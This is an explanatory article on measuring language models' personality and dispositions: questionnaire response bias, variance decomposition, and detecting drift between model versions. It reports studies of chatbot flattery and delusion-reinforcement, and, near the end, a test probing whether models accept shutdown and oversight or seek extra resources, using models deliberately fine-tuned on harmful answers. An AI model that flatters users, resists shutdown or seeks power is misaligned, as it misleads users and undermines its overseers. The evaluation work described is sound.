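A link in the "wrong" direction could still help predict behaviour if it were reliable. The design also makes links hard to find. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately and looked for correlations among runs of the same weights, but those runs may differ very little.

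Their next experiment avoids this problem. They told the models to be agreeable, which changed the self-reports a great deal, and then checked how well self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy each predicted which runs had received the instruction. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the instruction's wording. For sycophancy it was between −0.05 and 0.32, where zero means the score doesn't help with the prediction. The instruction changed how the models described themselves far more than it changed how often they gave in to a user.

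Questionnaires did much better in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which tested 18 models. Each model answered two Big Five questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short personal descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes". Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, but hardly at all for models without instruction fine-tuning. Among fine-tuned models, the larger ones generally gave more reliable scores.

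Serapio-García and colleagues then told four of the models to adopt profiles with a set level of some trait, such as extreme anxiety, and to write social media posts. A separate program rated the personality in the posts, and its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The peer-reviewed version, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 under the title *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, claims that scores are reliable and valid for some models under specific prompting setups.

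The two sets of results are compatible. In the experiment with posts, the model received the same profile before both the questionnaire and the writing task, and the two measures correlate because both follow that profile. A model told to be extremely anxious agrees that it worries a lot and also writes worried posts. This shows that a questionnaire can detect a persona placed in the context and that the persona affects the model's writing, but not that a chatbot's answers in its usual configuration reveal a tendency in its weights. The sycophancy task also required a decision, and an instruction to be agreeable may change a model's tone without changing its decisions.

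### What happens when the questions move

A questionnaire should give about the same result if the tester shuffles the statements. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, using a set of tests they call PERSIST. They collected over 2 million responses from 25 open models, ranging from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with the items in 250 different orders. Most of the experiments used a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable token, so sampling contributed little to the differences in responses.

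Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The other changes had mixed effects:

- **Rewording:** Using 100 paraphrases of each statement made answers more variable in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. It made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones.
- **Conversation history:** Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made the small models much less consistent and the large ones more consistent.
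- **Reasoning:** Models generally varied more when they wrote out their reasoning first, even though many of them assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the models produce different justifications on different runs, which lead to different answers. This comparison used a temperature of 0.6, so sampling had more influence.

They also rewrote statements that make little sense for a chatbot, replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so wording written for humans can't be the only cause of the variation.

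Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for genuine behavioural consistency is stronger than their results support. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. If a tester averages its answers over 250 random orders, the standard error is only about 0.02. Fleeson's participants also varied widely from one occasion to the next, yet their averages were stable. PERSIST does give testers good reason to distrust a single run of a questionnaire, just as Mischel's critics distrusted a single occasion.

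Averaging helps only with errors that cancel out. If something pushes every answer in the same direction, the average over 250 orders will be precise but still off in that direction.

### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10 per cent in human surveys. It is one form of response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question.

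Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured response bias in 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary. They used a Big Five questionnaire with 300 statements and compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered it. Their method relies on the reverse-keyed statements. Let *θ* be the trait, *b* the bias and *m* the midpoint of the scale. The average raw answers to forward-keyed statements (*F*) and reverse-keyed statements (*R*) should then be

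*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*.

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Solving for each gives

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

Suppose the flattering chatbot gives an average answer of 4 to statements like "Is helpful and unselfish with others" and also 4 to statements like "Starts quarrels with others". If the scale's midpoint is 3, its agreeableness score is a neutral 3 and its bias toward agreeing with statements is +1. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed statements would give it a 4 for agreeableness, while one with only reverse-keyed statements would give it a 2. A tester could therefore make the same chatbot look warm or hostile by choosing which statements to include.

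The same reasoning works across a group. People who agree more with the forward-keyed statements should agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. For the five traits, the correlations between the two ran from −.69 to −.82 in the human sample, but from +.61 to +.81 among the models. If *ρ* is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the systematic variation. For neuroticism, *ρ* was .68 among models, so the share was 84 per cent. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the systematic variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of that between people.

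Bias can also make a bad questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists usually check whether answers to different items on a scale are consistent with each other, and a model that agrees with everything passes easily if all the items are keyed in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks and found that models' answers were less consistent the closer a scale came to an even mix of forward- and reverse-keyed items (a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 for people). On evenly mixed scales, the consistency of the models' answers fell to about zero.

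Response bias can distort observed behaviour as well as questionnaire answers. If the riskier of two lotteries is always option B, a model that favours B whatever that option contains will appear risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues found at least as much response bias in behavioural tasks as in questionnaires.

Meyer and colleagues found that some models are biased towards agreeing with questionnaire items and others towards disagreeing. Sycophancy does not seem to explain this, even though agreeing with a questionnaire resembles agreeing with a user, because it should push every model towards "agree". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

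These results apply less strongly to the best commercial chatbots. Half the models in the main comparison had no more than about 7.5 billion parameters. The average bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for people.

The 81 to 90 per cent also describes differences between models. If every company trained its chatbot to be equally agreeable, agreeableness would add nothing to those differences, and bias could account for all of them, even if the chatbots were very agreeable. The figure therefore shows that questionnaires rank models badly, but an individual model could still have a strong tendency. In these data, though, the trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, so there was little sign that the models shared a strong profile.

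Response bias doesn't easily explain the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues reported. They mainly used the same 300-statement questionnaire, which has a nearly even mix of forward- and reverse-keyed statements, so a general tendency to agree should have lowered its reliability. Reliability was probably high because they varied the personal description in the context, and the better models answered consistently as the person described. Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, tested each model without a persona.

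Models may answer more consistently when they can tell what a questionnaire item measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that removing obvious clues to this made answers less consistent. The questionnaire profiles also did not match profiles based on the probabilities the models gave to pieces of text.

### Scenarios with a choice of answers

A test can also describe a situation and ask the model what to do. Lee, Lim and colleagues built one such test, TRAIT, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). They started with 71 statements from two human questionnaires and had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions. They then used GPT-4 and a large database of everyday situations to help write five scenarios for each description, 8,000 in all.

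Lee and colleagues, for example, turned the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable" into a preference for sociable hobbies, and then into a scenario about someone who walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. The model chooses among four options. Two suit a sociable person, such as continuing the walks with friends, and two suit a less sociable one, such as walking alone. They presented the options in two arrangements and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of any tendency to choose an option because of its position.

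Eight models were tested on both TRAIT and the Big Five Inventory. When the models could answer freely, they refused 3.1 per cent of TRAIT's Big Five questions and 53.9 per cent of the inventory's. Changing the order of the options altered 33.5 per cent of answers on TRAIT and 62 per cent on the inventory. Paraphrasing altered about a quarter of the answers on both.

The scenarios also show how much a model's choices depend on the situation. For agreeableness, the models split three to two across the five scenarios for 51.9 per cent of descriptions, and chose the same level all five times for only 11.7 per cent. Five fair coin tosses would split three to two 62.5 per cent of the time and all match 6.25 per cent. A model's choice in one scenario is therefore a weak guide to its choice in the next, so the score has to be averaged over many scenarios.

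TRAIT detects changes in weights. Lee and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on instructions scored 22.9 points higher on agreeableness than the original. Further training on preferences between answers changed the score by only 0.6 points. Nobody had told these models to adopt a persona, so the 22.9-point difference is better evidence of a tendency in the weights than a correlation produced by persona instructions.

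Choosing an answer from a list still differs from behaving in a conversation. A chatbot might select "tell your friend about the flaws" in a scenario and then praise Maya's plan in a conversation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that TRAIT doesn't cover free writing or long dialogues.

### Whether prediction requires a personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) object to giving models personality tests at all. They list six characteristics of human personality traits: they are internal factors, are stable over time, are consistent across situations, differ between individuals, influence and predict behaviour, and summarize that behaviour well. After reviewing studies that used Big Five tests, they conclude that models' responses don't fully meet any of the six, and that the tests therefore don't measure an equivalent of human personality.

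An engineer who only wants to predict when a chatbot will flatter can accept this conclusion and still measure the tendency, but she needs the measurement to be linked to behaviour. Zierahn and colleagues call the evidence for this link mixed, citing both Serapio-García's results and Han's.

She also needs stability over time, at least until the next release. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, found only limited stability when they repeated questionnaires. However, if the weights and configuration stay the same, a model without memory will give each answer to the same text with the same probability next month. So changes in scores suggest sampling, a different context or an unannounced update, and she can check for each.

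A model's consistency matters only across the situations where an evaluator wants to predict its behaviour. A chatbot that flatters upset users and criticizes calm ones is inconsistent, but anyone who knows how the user feels can predict what it will do. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem when trivial changes reverse the model's answer and nobody can predict which changes will do so.

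Differences between models matter to someone choosing which one to buy, but not to someone forecasting the behaviour of a model they already have. Zierahn and colleagues find that most models present a similar, socially desirable profile, with high agreeableness and low neuroticism. If all chatbots really did flatter users equally often, it would be easy to predict how often another one would.

A test score could predict flattery without identifying an internal cause, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. But an engineer would have more reason to trust her forecast in a new situation if she knew the cause, and she would need to know it to repair the model.

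Human trait words may be a poor fit for describing models' behaviour. For example, the questionnaire item "I leave my belongings around" is an odd one to give a program that owns nothing. An engineer can avoid trait words by measuring how often a chatbot praises plans that contain no prices. Zierahn and colleagues recommend looking for stable characteristics specific to models, such as how strictly a model follows instructions.

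### Requirements for a trait measure

The evidence favours scoring a model's behaviour over asking it to describe itself, but behavioural tests can also mislead. Testers have to state which behaviour, situations, dated model version and configuration their claim covers.

The test should also separate the trait from response bias. In the moral dilemmas, the user should argue for option A in half the cases and option B in the other half. Some trials should repeat the dilemma without the user's opinion, because a model may switch its answer for reasons unrelated to the user. A test with business plans should include good ones, since praise for a good plan isn't flattery.

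Testers who measure flattery by observing behaviour need many situations, several wordings of each, and repeated answers in new conversations. They can divide the situations into two random halves and compare the rates of flattery. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the test needs more situations. Repeating each situation lets testers estimate how much of the variation comes from the model, how much from the context and how much from sampling.

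Finally, the score should predict behaviour that wasn't part of the test, preferably in ordinary conversations and without an instruction to adopt a persona. If an AI model rates those conversations, people should check a sample of its ratings.

A questionnaire could pass the same check. If a chatbot's answers to "Is helpful and unselfish with others" reliably predicted how often successive versions flattered users, the company could use them as a quick warning, even if nobody knew why the answers predicted flattery. Without that evidence, a chatbot calling itself an honest critic gives the company little reason to expect honest criticism of Maya's plan.

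## Separating lasting tendency, context and chance in the scores

Suppose a company gives ten chatbots the same business plans and has raters score every reply for flattery from 1 to 7. Some chatbots will score higher than others on nearly every plan. Some will score high only on certain plans or with certain users, and every score will depend partly on chance. Latent state-trait theory uses an equation to separate these sources of variation in people, and testers can apply it more cleanly to language models than to people.

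### The same contexts for every model

The tester needs several models, the same contexts for all of them, and at least two answers from each model in each context. Each score is then a sum of five terms:

score = overall average + shared effect of the context + model's general level + model's own reaction to the context + sampling

For example, the average score over all chatbots and plans is 3. Maya sounds upset when she submits her plan, which raises the chatbots' scores by 1 on average. One chatbot generally scores 0.5 above average, and Maya's message raises its score by 1.5 more than it raises the average chatbot's. This reply happens to score 1 point lower than the chatbot's usual reply to her, so the raters give it 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 5.

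Every chatbot answered Maya, so the tester can subtract the shared effect, which psychologists can't do if they haven't recorded their participants' situations. If each chatbot received different plans, one could look like a flatterer only because more of its plans came from upset users.

The sampling term also includes the raters' inconsistency. To separate the two, the tester can have raters score some of the replies twice.

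### Consistency, occasion specificity and reliability

Once the tester has removed the effects that all models share, three sources of variance remain. Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, and the variances of unrelated sources add up. In an invented example, the total is 1.00:

- differences between the models' general levels: 0.30
- the models' own reactions to particular contexts (model-by-context variance): 0.50
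- sampling: 0.20

Consistency is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from the trait, here 0.30. Occasion specificity is the share that comes from the occasion, here 0.50. Reliability is their sum, 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is chance. *Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis* applies these definitions to a screening questionnaire for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It points out that a measure of something that depends strongly on the situation can be perfectly reliable even if people's scores change a lot between two sittings.

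Some researchers leave error out of the denominator. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, a study of smokers' moods, defines consistency and specificity as shares of the variance left after removing error. By that convention, the invented example has a consistency of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 and a specificity of 0.625. Two published figures are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

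The tester can estimate the three variances from covariances, which measure how much two sets of scores rise and fall together across the models. Scores from two different contexts share only the models' general levels, so their covariance estimates the trait variance (0.30). Two answers from the same context also share the models' reactions to that context, so their covariance is higher (0.80). The difference between the two covariances is the model-by-context variance (0.50), and the rest of the total variance is sampling variance (0.20).

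*Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* uses this method with two test halves on each of two occasions, and cites evidence that it gives nearly unbiased estimates with as few as ten people. That is encouraging for testers with only ten models, but an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If models' general levels follow a bell curve, the true variance between ten models' average scores could plausibly be from about half to more than three times the estimate.

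### More contexts or more answers

In the invented example, a single answer is a poor measure of a chatbot's general level, because only 0.30 of the variance between chatbots comes from that level. Averaging helps, but by an amount that depends on what the tester averages over. The mean of five answers in each of ten contexts contains ten different reactions to context and fifty different draws of sampling, so the general level's share rises to

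0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50/10 + 0.20/50) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.004) ≈ 0.85.

Zhang (2026), in *The Label Defines the Timescale*, derives the general rule, for any individual measured repeatedly. With trait variance *T*, state variance *S* and noise variance *N*, the trait's share of the variance in an average over *D* separate occasions with *M* measurements on each is

*T* / (*T* + *S*/*D* + *N*/(*DM*)).

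Extra measurements on one occasion reduce only the noise. State variance shrinks only as the number of separate occasions grows. For a company that can afford to score fifty replies per chatbot, the rule gives very different results depending on how it spreads them:

| Contexts | Answers in each | Share due to the general level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.96 |

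Even with a million answers to Maya's plan, the share could not rise above 0.375. But with only one answer in each context, the tester can't tell a reaction to context from chance. A sensible compromise is to use many contexts and collect several answers in at least some of them.

Zhang assumes that the occasions are far enough apart for the states on them to be unrelated. With people, that usually means waiting. Waiting makes no difference to a model without memory, so the contexts have to differ in content. Ten rewordings of Maya's message count as little more than one context. If a chatbot's reactions to the ten contexts correlate at .5, for instance, the state variance in the average is 0.275 instead of 0.05, and the general level's share falls from 0.85 to 0.52.

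A benchmark can also rank models almost identically every time it is run and still predict their behaviour elsewhere less well than that stability suggests. If the company runs the same ten contexts again with fresh answers, the chatbots' averages on the two runs should correlate at about .99, because their reactions to those ten contexts recur along with their general levels. With ten new contexts, the correlation should be about .85.

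### Replaying the same occasion

A tester can measure a model's expected score in a given context directly by repeatedly sending the same text to the same weights in the same configuration. If the model keeps no memory between runs, no answer affects the next one, and the average score approaches the expected score as the number of runs grows. This method wouldn't work for Anna on the morning of her exam, because by a second sitting she would already have answered the questionnaire and might also have taken the exam.

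The tester should use the same temperature as the deployed chatbot. At a temperature of zero, the scores would show almost no chance variation, even if the chatbot's users see a lot of it.

Suppose a chatbot flatters in 10 per cent of replies overall but in four of its five replies to one plan. If the plan made no difference, that would happen about once in 2,200 sets of five. Two flattering replies in five are much weaker evidence that the plan matters. Among 200 plans, about 16 would draw two or more flattering replies by chance, so the tester should collect new replies to the plans that stand out before drawing conclusions about them.

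The study of Reddit posts by Harry and colleagues had no replays, so the 74 per cent of variance it found within people includes error. The figure also describes the Reddit users in their Chameleon dataset, not language models.

Errors in scoring the posts may account for much of the within-person variation. Harry and colleagues scored each post by two methods, and the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average. Profiles across all 26 scales agreed much better, at .71. The researchers argue that noise can't explain the result because the within-person share hardly varies from scale to scale, but the shares would also be similar if error dominated every scale.

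*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a later analysis of the same posts, found that even more of the variance in Big Five scores lies within people, with only about 1 per cent between them. It corrected for chance differences between users' three-post averages, which make users look more different from each other than they are. Taken literally, the result would mean that people's writing on Reddit shows almost no stable personality, but three noisy scores may be too few to detect one, given how poorly the two scoring methods agree.

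Harry and Feng also had one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, act out a fixed written persona for each user. Differences between the simulated people accounted for 80 to 91 per cent of the variance in its ratings. The model used the same weights for every persona, so these differences came from the context and are not evidence of differences between models.

### Conditional traits

Studies of people usually treat occasion specificity as a measure of something temporary. With a language model, researchers can replay an occasion, and much of its effect recurs, except for the part due to random sampling. If a chatbot flatters Maya in nearly every replay of her message, the flattery is a state of each conversation, but the chatbot's readiness to react this way lasts as long as its weights and configuration stay the same.

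A conditional trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A chatbot that flatters users whenever they are distressed has one. After his attack on broad traits, Mischel worked with Yuichi Shoda on such patterns in people, known as if-then profiles. An example is a student who always grows quiet in front of a professor.

Repeated flattery in reply to one message shows only that the chatbot reacts to that exact text. It might be responding to Maya's distress, to her spelling or to the word "bakery". To find out, the tester can write two versions of each of many plans, one from a calm user and one from a distressed user, and check whether the difference in flattery also appears on plans that weren't used to form the hypothesis.

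Suppose the results for two chatbots are as follows:

| | Calm users | Distressed users | Average on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Chatbot B | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A company that looked only at the chatbots' equal averages would miss how A's rate of flattery changes with the share of distressed users. If one user in ten is distressed, A flatters in 9 per cent of conversations and B in 25 per cent. On a support line where eight users in ten are distressed, A's rate is 37 per cent. The company could predict A's rate in both settings from A's profile, but not from its average.

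Finding the condition also makes some of the model-by-context variance useful. If the user's mood accounts for 0.35 of the 0.50 model-by-context variance in the invented example, then the variance from lasting differences between chatbots is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 among distressed users. One answer to a distressed user would then be about twice as informative about how a chatbot treats distressed users as one answer to a random user is about its general level.

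The conditions that trigger a reaction can be hard to find, and a tester who searches through enough possible conditions will find some that fit by chance. A reaction that nobody can describe in advance helps predict behaviour only in the contexts already tested.

### Model-specific reactions to words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, ran the crossed design with words as the contexts. They asked ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, concrete or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times at a temperature of 1, giving about 74.9 million ratings in total.

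Their terms differ from those of latent state-trait theory, and "trait" means almost the opposite:

| Their term | What it measures | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | What all the models agree on about a word | Shared effect of the context |
| Bias | How high a model rates words in general | Model's general level |
| Idiosyncrasy | How a model rates a particular word, beyond the other two | Model's own reaction to the context |
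| Residual | Differences between repeated ratings | Sampling |

Agreement across all the models accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance in ratings on average. Differences in how individual models rated particular words accounted for 16.9 per cent, ranging from 4.8 per cent for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0 per cent for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings without these differences, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033 per cent of the variance to them, so the result isn't a by-product of the method.

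The 16.9 per cent is a share of all the variance, including variance common to the models. Without that common variance, the share would be about a quarter, which is the figure to compare with the 0.50 in the invented example.

A model's reactions are also consistent across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted how a model would depart from the others on one scale, using either its own departures on the other 13 scales or another model's. The model's own departures explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as the other model's. They conclude that individuality lies in how a model reacts to particular words, and treat its general level as a response bias, comparable to agreeing with every statement.

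This is reasonable for ratings of single words, where a general tendency to pick high numbers means little, but it would be a mistake for flattery. A chatbot that praises every plan more than other chatbots do has a high general level, which is what its users would complain about. The crossed design measures that level but can't show whether it reflects a bias or a trait. To tell the two apart, the tester needs something like the reverse-keyed statements that Meyer and colleagues used, or a mix of good and bad plans.

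The word ratings are strong evidence that models differ in stable, specific ways, because they rest on exact replays and a very large number of contexts. They are weak evidence about conversations, because each scale had only one fixed prompt, except positivity, which had two. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences would persist in richer contexts or predict what models do there. *DEPART* (2026) splits models' scores on multilingual benchmarks in a similar way. On reasoning, the largest share, 46 per cent, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks.

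### Shifts under invented life events

Larger contexts can change questionnaire scores substantially. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, first in a neutral context and then in contexts describing six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or job loss. When GPT-4o-mini was told it was going through a divorce, its extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion score rose by up to 9.3 points when the event was a new relationship or a marriage.

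Repeated scores agreed well in the neutral context, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable native personality that situations modify. But agreement between repeated runs in one context shows only that sampling adds little variance, not that a trait persists across contexts. Yu and colleagues also reran any assessment whose runs agreed too poorly, which makes the published scores look steadier than the models were.

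The shifts could also have a simpler explanation. The prompts included the instruction "Immerse yourself fully in this situation" and the model's scores from its first test. A model that follows instructions would change its answers even if it would treat users no differently. The experiment shows that models can portray the effects of a divorce, but it doesn't show that they have a conditional trait.

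Some numbers also conflict. According to the text, Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness fell by more than 12 points after a divorce, but a summary table lists its average change for that event as the smallest of any model.

When a score starts near the end of its scale, a difference in reactions to context may come from the scale rather than from the model. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to play characters with low or high neuroticism. After a divorce, the neuroticism scores of the low group rose by up to 6.17 points, while those of the high group fell by 2.65. The high group had started at about 55 out of 60, so their scores had little room to rise. A chatbot that already scored nearly 7 for flattery with calm users would have the same problem.

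The study tests several models in the same situations with repeated runs, which is most of what the crossed design requires. Dividing its variance would separate the shared effect of a situation, such as how much a divorce raises neuroticism in every model, from each model's own reaction. For this reason, Harry and Feng recommend reporting differences between individuals separately from their individual reactions to context. Without this breakdown, low consistency could mean either that each model reacts differently or that the scores are mostly noise.

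### Choosing a reference group

A company with a single chatbot can't calculate the chatbot's consistency. Consistency is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between individuals, and one model alone provides no such differences. The company first has to choose other models to compare it with, and the result depends on which ones it chooses.

Suppose the variance of 0.30 between general levels came from ten chatbots made by different companies. Ten successive versions of one chatbot might be much more alike, with a variance of 0.03. If the variance from reactions to context and from sampling stayed the same, the consistency would fall from 0.30 to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 0.04, even though the flattering chatbot could belong to both groups and behave identically in each. Similarly, the shares Kriegmair and Wulff report describe their ten models, which include two from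 the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Another ten models might give different figures.

The right group of models to compare depends on the decision. A buyer choosing a chatbot should compare the ones on the market, while a developer checking whether an update made a model worse should compare its versions.

If the question is simply how much one chatbot flatters, no group is necessary. The tester can report its average with a margin of error, and can still separate the effect of context from sampling by repeating answers. Suppose a chatbot averages 3.0 over 100 plans with five replies to each, and that its scores have a variance of 1.2 between plans and 0.8 between replies to the same plan. The standard error is then

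√(1.2/100 + 0.8/500) ≈ 0.12,

so its average over all plans of this kind probably lies between 2.8 and 3.2. Here the variance between plans includes the effects that other models would share, because with one model nothing can separate them from the chatbot's own reactions. A high score for distressed users might reflect something peculiar to this chatbot, or something that every chatbot does.

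## Testing whether a model's dispositions changed between two versions

A chatbot's developer knows when the version changed, but customers often don't, because AI companies can replace a model and keep its name. If the flattering chatbot's average score rose from 3.0 in March to 3.4 in June, an outside tester has to work out whether the model changed, and then whether its dispositions changed. A disposition here is a lasting tendency in the weights, and disposition drift is a change in those tendencies between two versions.

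### Models that change under the same name

In an early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1 per cent in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them in June, but 27 per cent of its opinions changed. To see how many would have changed by chance, the researchers also ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8 per cent of questions for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27 per cent.

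GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent in the June version, which called nearly all of the 1,000 test numbers composite. Half of the numbers were prime. If all of them had been composite, the June version would have scored almost perfectly. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70 per cent of the June programs passed.

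OpenAI offered these openly as different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. To find out how often providers change a model without announcing it, they monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models to other companies' software. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. None of the changes were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and all but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability.

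In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and running it for a year costs about 14 cents per endpoint. But new serving software can also trigger an alarm. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), which studies the same problem, lists fine-tuning, storing the weights at lower precision and editing the system prompt among the possible changes. An alarm is a reason to check whether the chatbot's flattery has changed, but the chatbot may flatter as often as before.

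*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a large change in behaviour under the model name "gpt-5-chat-latest". The researchers had a language model play a trusting user prone to conspiracy theories or mania, and ran 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models from 14 opening messages. Graders marked harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In the SpiralBench benchmark's August 2025 results for the same model name and opening messages, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one. In the researchers' own results from October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful.

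OpenAI's documentation states that this name "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so OpenAI had not promised a fixed model. The scores for ChatGPT-4o stayed roughly level over the same two months, which makes it less likely that a change in the simulated user or the grading caused the reversal. But the study used only 14 opening messages and had no repeat run within either month, so it doesn't show how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ.

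Comparing the behaviour of two versions does not show whether the weights or the configuration changed. The configuration can have a large effect on behaviour. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presents the two as the same model.

### Questions, doses and a reference version

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks a test of a model's dispositions the way a laboratory checks a new scale. The laboratory weighs one object twice, then weighs an object of known mass, and also works out the smallest difference the scale can register.

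The test uses stems, which are questions each designed to reveal one disposition. For example, a stem might ask whether the model would accept being shut down by its operator. A language model rewrote each stem in six ways. Thirty stems measure self-interest, meaning whether the tested model seeks more resources, access or influence than its task needs. Another 30 measure whether it accepts human oversight. A further 35 single questions, from the public collection HarmBench, measure whether it refuses harmful requests.

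A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies the replies. On self-interest, a reply can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. The aligned rate is the percentage of aligned replies. Drift is the newer version's aligned rate minus the older version's, in percentage points.

To check that the test responds to real changes, Kaplan deliberately changed two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning them on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The dose was the percentage of answers that were subtly harmful rather than correct, and it ranged from 0 to 100. The questions and the amount of training were the same at every dose.

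The version trained only on correct advice serves as the reference. If Kaplan had compared the harmful versions with the original model, he would have mixed the effect of the harmful answers with the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and the rate for Qwen with its reasoning switched off fell by 31.

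### The null test and resampling by stem

In the null test, each version answers every question twice, and Kaplan compares the two sets of replies. Both sets come from the same weights and configuration, so the true drift is zero and any measured drift is noise. Across 40 combinations of version and setting, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 combinations, which matches the expected error rate of about one in twenty.

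Chen and colleagues did repeat runs for a similar purpose, but their figures aren't comparable with these because their 7.0 per cent is the share of all answers that changed, while drift is only the net change. If four answers in a hundred become aligned and three stop being aligned, seven have changed but the drift is 1 percentage point.

The null test also misses some noise, because both sets of replies come from one trained model on one server. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different servers, its readings varied by up to about 3 points. Two fine-tunes on the same data can also differ if they start from different random numbers. Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes to check this, and the results agreed within their margins of error.

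Those margins have to account for the six wordings of each question not being independent. Kaplan draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each question together. He calculates the drift for that draw, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. In one comparison, the similarity between wordings tripled the variance, so 180 wordings gave about as much information as 60 unrelated questions. Treating the wordings as independent would have made the interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 3.

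### The smallest change the test can detect

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, and it equals 2.8 standard errors. A result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all results would be significant. For 80 per cent to be significant, the true drift must be 0.84 standard errors larger, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

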